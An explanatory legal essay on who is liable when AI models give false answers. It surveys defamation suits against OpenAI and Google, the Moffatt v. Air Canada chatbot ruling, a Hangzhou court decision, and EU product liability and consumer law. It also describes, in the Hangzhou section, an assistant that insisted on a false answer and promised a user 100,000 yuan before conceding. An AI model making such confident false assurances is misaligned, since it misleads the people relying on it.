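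Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been, and Georgia law requires negligence. The court also treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights, the subject of his broadcasts, and found no actual malice. OpenAI had worked to reduce hallucinations and warned users about them, and Walters had no evidence that anyone there knew this answer was likely to be false.

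The ruling helps AI companies, but it involved a user who already had the document that disproved the AI's answer. Few people who ask about a solar installer or a doctor have such a document.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that its customers believed false statements about it in Google's AI Overviews. In its March complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), the company says that AI Overviews repeatedly and falsely described it as a target of lawsuits by the state's attorney general. One version listed hidden fees and high-pressure sales tactics among the accusations. Another implied that Wolf River was among the companies that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

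The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022 and several lenders in 2024. According to the complaint, the first overview cited four sources, none of which mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a radio station's report, did not name the company. The complaint does not say this about the third, a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden solar fees, so that article may have mentioned Wolf River and led the system to connect the company with the lawsuits. The fourth was a customer review.

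The complaint gives unusually specific losses, all from March 3 to March 11, 2025.

| Customer | What happened, according to Wolf River | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First contract holder | Cancelled, citing lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
| Prospective customer | Refused a proposal, citing the attorney general's lawsuit | $26,400 |
| Second contract holder | Cancelled despite reassurance from the chief executive | $150,000 |
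| Non-profit organisation | Cancelled a solar project and a lighting project | $174,044 |

The contract prices total about $390,000, but the lost profit would be smaller. Wolf River would also have to show that the customers left because of the overviews rather than genuine complaints or bad reviews. The second contract is the strongest example because the customer contacted the company about claims that closely match the wording of an overview.

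These remain allegations. Quinn Emanuel described the case as pending, and no later ruling appears to be public. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to prove negligence rather than actual malice, which would make its task much easier than Walters's.

The complaint also argues that Google created the statements and so acted as an "information content provider", the term Section 230 uses for whoever creates or develops information. This argument is meant to counter a possible defence under that law.

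### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The complaint lists 22 statements from Google's AI products between August and October of that year, including false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. Some of them involved an ex-wife who does not exist, but Starbuck can still sue over accusations attributed to her.

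On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the allegations as true and decide only whether the claimant could possibly win. Google did not argue that the statements were true, and for this motion it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. Its three objections concerned publication, actual malice and damage. Section 230 was not among them, so the court did not rule on it.

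Google disputed publication, objecting that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. It also accused him of deliberately misusing its AI tools to produce them, according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). This could be a strong defence. One of the products in the complaint is Gemma, a model that Google releases mainly for developers. If Starbuck or his associates obtained a statement by prompting such a model, the public may never have seen it.

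Adams left that question for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about claims they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had produced an output stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while calling the others false. Adams replied that the output could be accurate, and that the court could not assume otherwise at this stage.

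Such an admission is very weak evidence. A model can generate a precise number of users without access to any usage records, just as ChatGPT generated assurances that the Varghese case was real without checking a database. Google's logs would be far more useful.

For this motion, both sides agreed that Starbuck is a public figure. To show actual malice, he relied partly on another output that described the AI as deliberately biased against him. His better argument is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and exchanged emails with a Google employee. Google's legal department also received written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams did not know what the notices contained, but held that they might show responsible people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing.

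Starbuck also described fears for his family's safety, and Adams accepted this distress as sufficient damage under either state's law. The ruling does not establish that any of Starbuck's allegations are true. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two people who approached his client could become a problem later.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews that described him as a murderer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

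Keene alleges that in May 2025 an overview said he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not say this. A later overview said the sentence was for the murders of three women. This may be another conflation, because the story in *Black Bird* also involves a prisoner suspected of serial murder, but no court has traced the source of the error.

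Keene says that he complained to Google several times in May and June 2025 and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error in its AI. In an amended complaint of October 14, 2026, he alleges that the false statements continued, including a claim in a June 2026 overview that he was in a North Carolina prison and one in September that he was a former drug "kingpin". Google had not yet responded to the new allegations when Bot Mutiny reported on them.

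If Keene can prove that he warned Google and the same claim kept appearing, he will have better evidence of fault than Walters had. However, a complaint may not stop the error. A search engine can remove a link permanently, but an AI system may write a new overview for each search and can repeat the mistake in different words.

### Warnings, rare searches and induced answers

AI companies' main defence is that they warn readers about errors. Courts have varied widely in how they treat this defence, partly because the warnings differed and partly because the cases are at different stages.

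| Case | Warning | Court's response |
|---|---|---|
| Walters | Terms of use, and a message that ChatGPT could not open the document | Helped OpenAI win, after the court had seen the evidence |
| Munich | Google said that users know about AI errors and can check the links | Rejected |
| Wolf River | Allegedly a note that generative AI is experimental, visible only after clicking "Show more" | No ruling yet |
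| Starbuck | A disclaimer that neither side had put before the court | Too early to decide |
| Keene | A notice that AI "may include mistakes" | Too early to decide, because the parties dispute whether it appeared |

According to the legal news service Mealey's (2026), Google argued in the Keene case in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since Google offers the overviews as answers and people use them because they are usually right. A warning about the particular answer, like the one ChatGPT gave Riehl, is more persuasive than small print about AI in general, which gives a customer little reason to doubt a specific claim about a lawsuit.

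Google can also fairly argue that these errors appear in few searches. The Munich text appeared when someone combined the publisher's name with a word for a scam, which most people looking for a history book would not type. But Google's autocomplete suggested that search, and Google did not dispute this. Wolf River alleges that autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so a false overview could lead worried customers to search for the lawsuit, which would make the suggestion more likely to appear to others.

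A rare error can still be expensive, as the $150,000 solar contract shows. But a screenshot proves only that one person saw the text, and Keene's statement that tens of millions of people could access the overviews does not show how many read about him. The companies hold records that could show how many people saw the text, so discovery is especially important in these cases.

The defence that a claimant induced the false answer applies mainly to chatbots and developer tools. It is weak against Wolf River if customers found the overviews themselves. In Starbuck's case, it may succeed once the court has the prompts.

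The Walters and Munich judgments do not directly conflict. Walters sought damages over a private answer that its only known reader did not believe, and he had to prove fault. The publishers in the Munich case sought an order to stop a statement that any Google user could encounter, and they did not have to prove fault.

### An invented business cannot sue, and neither can its rivals

Defamation law protects real people and companies. Dr. Nair could bring a claim similar to the one in Munich. Dr. Whitlow is imaginary and has no reputation to lose, so nothing an assistant says about her can defame her.

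Real doctors who lose patients to Dr. Whitlow have no obvious claim either. Defamation requires a statement about the person claiming it, and an assistant that recommends Dr. Whitlow and leaves out Dr. Oduya has made no statement about Dr. Oduya. Businesses also have no obvious claim if an assistant credits a real competitor with an accreditation it does not hold. They may lose customers, but the false statement is only about the competitor and is favorable to it.

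Even a false statement about a real business may not be defamatory. The overviews that described Anna Mae's and the Viridian Bookshop as closed could have driven away customers without making anyone think less of either business. English courts considered a similar false statement in *Ratcliffe v Evans* (1892), in which a newspaper had wrongly reported that an engineering firm no longer existed. They treated it as a separate wrong, now called malicious falsehood, for which the claimant has to prove malice. Malice would be difficult to prove if a model had simply confused two bakeries.

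Rivals may also be able to sue under competition law. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint from plastic surgeons about an AI Overview that described a medical procedure, because it found that the overview was not false when read as a whole. But according to PPC Land, the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview, even one about a procedure rather than the surgeons themselves. A doctor who loses patients to an invented competitor might try a similar argument, but no court appears to have heard such a case.

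The doctor would also have to know about the loss. Wolf River's employees found the overviews in September 2024, but the company could connect the overviews to lost contracts only because customers explained why they were cancelling. A patient who goes looking for Dr. Whitlow has no reason to tell Dr. Oduya. The amount at stake would also rarely cover a lawyer's fees.

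## Claims by customers who relied on false information

Defamation law doesn't help a customer misled by an assistant, because the false statement is not about the customer. Suppose Nora Lindqvist (also fictional) asks a general assistant to suggest a weekend trip. It recommends the Ellery Glass Caves, outside Port Ellery, and gives their opening hours. She spends $640 on non-refundable train tickets and a hotel, then discovers that the caves don't exist. The railway and the hotel supplied what she paid for, so any claim would have to be against the company that runs the assistant. She could try contract, negligence, product liability or consumer protection law.

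### Terms of use

To win a contract claim, Lindqvist must show that she had an agreement with the company, that the company broke it, and that this caused her loss. She probably has an agreement, since people usually accept terms of use when they open an account. A breach is much harder to show, because such terms typically promise access to a service, not correct answers. OpenAI's terms warned that outputs could be inaccurate, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. Terms may also cap damages.

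Consumer law overrides some of these terms. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform paid services with reasonable care and skill, and they cannot contract out of that duty. Lindqvist would still have to show that a careful company would have prevented the answer. The law is unsettled on how the duty applies to an assistant's individual answers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

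Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relies. The best-known ruling about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

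Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

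Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another, and should not have to check one against the other.

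Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 with the discount. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. In an email discussion among academic lawyers, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Low (2024) asked which terms Air Canada meant and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer. Air Canada had relied on its terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

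### Why Lindqvist's case is harder than Moffatt's

Air Canada wrote the refund rule, so it could have tested its chatbot against a single page. A general assistant is harder to test because it answers questions about millions of businesses that its provider does not run. Air Canada was also selling Moffatt the flights, whereas the assistant's provider sold Lindqvist neither the train tickets nor the hotel. Customers have good reason to trust an airline about its own fares, but less reason to assume an AI company knows about caves near Port Ellery.

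Lindqvist's loss is also purely financial. Courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for financial loss caused by careless words unless the speaker took on responsibility to the listener. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), Britain's House of Lords accepted that a bank could take on this responsibility by vouching for a client's finances. But the bank had given its reference "without responsibility", so it did not have to pay. An AI company could argue that its warnings have the same effect, although later British legislation restricts the use of such disclaimers against consumers.

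The customer must also show that her reliance was reasonable. Detailed opening hours and a link to a source in the AI's answer would support her claim. A prominent warning would weaken it, as would the fact that one phone call to the hotel could have exposed the error. The Munich court did not expect readers to check every AI Overview, but it was deciding whether to stop a false statement, not whether to compensate someone who had relied on it.

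To prove negligence, she would need to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Based on the audits, possible precautions might include searching before answering or looking up each name. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, search added about seven cents to the cost of each answer. A company that left search off to save that amount would have to explain why doing so was reasonable for travel advice, though search would not have guaranteed a correct answer.

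### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has considered a claim much closer to Lindqvist's. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general AI assistant about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. City News Service reports that he was helping a sibling apply to college and that the assistant gave the wrong location for a main campus. Sixth Tone reports that the assistant made up a campus.

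When Liang objected, the assistant insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. He then showed it the university's official admissions information. It admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court rejected the whole claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's summary because the judgment was not public.

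The promise of compensation did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations, and an AI system is neither. The court also held that the assistant was not the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used it to communicate an offer or shown any willingness to be bound by its output, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. This reasoning might not protect a company like Air Canada, which put a chatbot on its site to explain its own terms.

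Liang also argued that the false information had misled him, made him miss a chance to apply, and led him to spend time and money checking facts and pursuing the claim. The court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report in the Chinese legal press, list four reasons for this: such a service has no single specific use to test its quality against, its output is not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot fully predict or control that output, and liability without fault might hold back the industry.

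Because the alleged loss was purely financial, the false answer was not unlawful in itself. Liang had to show that the company had breached a duty of care, and the court described three such duties:

- The provider must strictly screen for content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings at the time when an answer could affect important interests such as personal safety or property.
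- It must use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry, such as retrieval-augmented generation. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards.

In a comment accompanying Song and Wu's report, the law professor Cheng Xiao explains that the duty to block illegal content is a duty to achieve a result, so any failure counts as fault. The provider only has to take reasonable measures to make its output accurate.

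The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval. The court found that these measures were enough. It also found no evidence of a loss, or that the false answer had affected the decision about where to apply.

Lindqvist has receipts and went to Port Ellery because of the answer, so she could supply the evidence of loss and causation that was missing from Liang's case. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, she would still lose if the provider had displayed its warnings and used standard technology. She would have a better case against a provider that had done neither, such as a company that had built a cheap travel assistant without search or warnings.

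### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, Lindqvist would not have to prove negligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, requires a claimant to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Unlike the Hangzhou court, it treats AI systems as products, even if people use them over the internet. It also covers free products if a business supplies them commercially.

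Her claim would fail because the $640 is pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover. It covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself lead to liability.

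Suppose instead that she followed the assistant's directions up a hillside, fell and broke her ankle. Personal injury is on the list, so she could claim for medical bills and lost earnings, and for pain where national law allows. She probably could not claim for the train tickets, because she would have wasted that money even if she had not fallen. The guide who stopped two tourists in Peru was worried about this kind of danger.

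Even if she had broken her ankle, the provider would argue that directions to a cave are information, like those in a guidebook, and not a product. According to the preamble, software is a product but information is not, so the rules should not apply to the content of an e-book. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), holding that the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms were not a product. Two people had become critically ill after relying on the book.

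Lindqvist could reply that the software that generated the directions was defective. Unlike a printed guidebook, the software writes new text for each reader, and the preamble makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. Both readings are plausible. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

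If she won that argument, the other rules would favour her. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and terms of use cannot exclude liability. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, without explaining how the AI works. A company can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be weak for an error as well known as hallucination. A court could still reduce her compensation if she had been careless on the hillside.

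### When and where the directive applies

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. In May, a correction in the EU's official journal (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union), *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed the date from December 9. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them. AI companies often update their assistants, so courts may have to decide which updates are substantial enough to bring an older assistant under the new rules.

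Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, and many were running late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summary by the law firm Reed Smith from about August 2026, sorted the 27 countries by progress.

| Progress by about August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
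| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and Austria published a draft that month. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026) found no sign that the Austrian government had sent a bill to parliament (*Neue Produkthaftung*). Other countries may have acted since the summer. CMS's *Transposition Time* says Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

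A directive binds governments, and a customer generally cannot rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private company. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to use the old national rules for the time being.

The directive leaves other national claims intact, including contract and negligence, so whether a customer can claim for a wasted trip still depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new legislation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules in October.

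### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law may suit Lindqvist best, because it often covers financial loss. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and a customer who loses money as a result can claim damages without proving carelessness or intent. Lindqvist would have to show that the answer was misleading despite any warnings, and that the provider was responsible for it.

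In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia rejected the consumer regulator's claim that Google was responsible for misleading adverts in its search results. It held that Google had not misled anyone, because users would understand that it was only passing on what advertisers claimed. This defence should be weaker when an assistant invents a place, such as a cave, because it is not passing on anyone's claim. The defence would be stronger if the assistant had accurately summarised a false web page and named its source.

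EU law on unfair commercial practices fits these claims less well because it applies to conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A provider could argue that it was only answering a question, not promoting the caves or the train. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, but customers cannot sue under the federal statute it enforces. They have to use state laws, which vary.

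Regulators have acted against companies accused of misleading customers about their own AI products. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service performed like a human lawyer unless it had evidence. In October 2025, the Australian regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper subscription that did not include the Copilot assistant. Neither case concerned an AI assistant's false answer about another business. The same approach could work against a provider that falsely advertised its assistant as a reliable travel planner, because the provider itself would have made the false claim.

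In April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. In October 2025, it placed Google's search business under a special regulatory regime that covers AI Overviews but initially left out the Gemini assistant. The regime lets the authority set rules for how Google treats users and businesses, but it does not compensate someone like Lindqvist.

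Public enforcement matters because few people will sue over $640. Moffatt managed without a lawyer because the tribunal decided the case on written evidence and charged C$125. A group action could spread the costs, but each customer may have been sent to a different invented place, seen different warnings and lost a different amount. The visitors to Weldborough would be easier to group because they were looking for the same springs, but the obvious defendant is the tour company that published the article.

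### Paid recommendations and purchases inside an assistant

A provider that takes money for a recommendation will find it harder to argue that it was only answering a question. EU law already requires traders to disclose which search results are adverts or were ranked higher in return for payment. It is less clear whether a written recommendation counts as a search result. A business invented by the AI has no owner to buy an advert, but a fraudster can buy one for a fake business they have planted, and the provider would then be paid to promote it.

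Money recovered from those who plant false recommendations may go to a platform rather than to customers. *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a ruling against companies that offered an AI tool for writing such posts. The court found that they had breached their duty of care and ordered two of them to pay 100,000 yuan to the social media platform, which had sued for unfair competition.

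If customers could pay inside the assistant, its provider would be more closely linked to the sale. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online marketplace can lose its protection from consumer claims if an average customer would think that the product came from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its control. An assistant that described a cave tour in its own words, took the payment and sent the confirmation might give that impression. But a court would first have to decide whether the assistant counts as an online platform under the Act.

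Under the Product Liability Directive, a platform that gives this impression can be liable as a distributor would be, but only if it fails to promptly identify a responsible company in the EU. This would help someone who bought a dangerous product, but not someone who paid for a tour that didn't exist. The tour customer could seek a refund from the seller or the card company. Lindqvist cannot, because the railway and the hotel fulfilled their contracts.

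Some assistants can now make purchases as well as recommend them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. It adds that the new directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

If an AI agent had chosen the caves and booked the trip, Lindqvist might never have read the false description, so she could not easily claim that she had relied on it. She would do better to argue that the company had agreed to book a trip for her and had not taken reasonable care. That would look more like a complaint against a travel agent, and the company would need to explain why its agent had paid for the train and hotel without checking that there were caves to visit.
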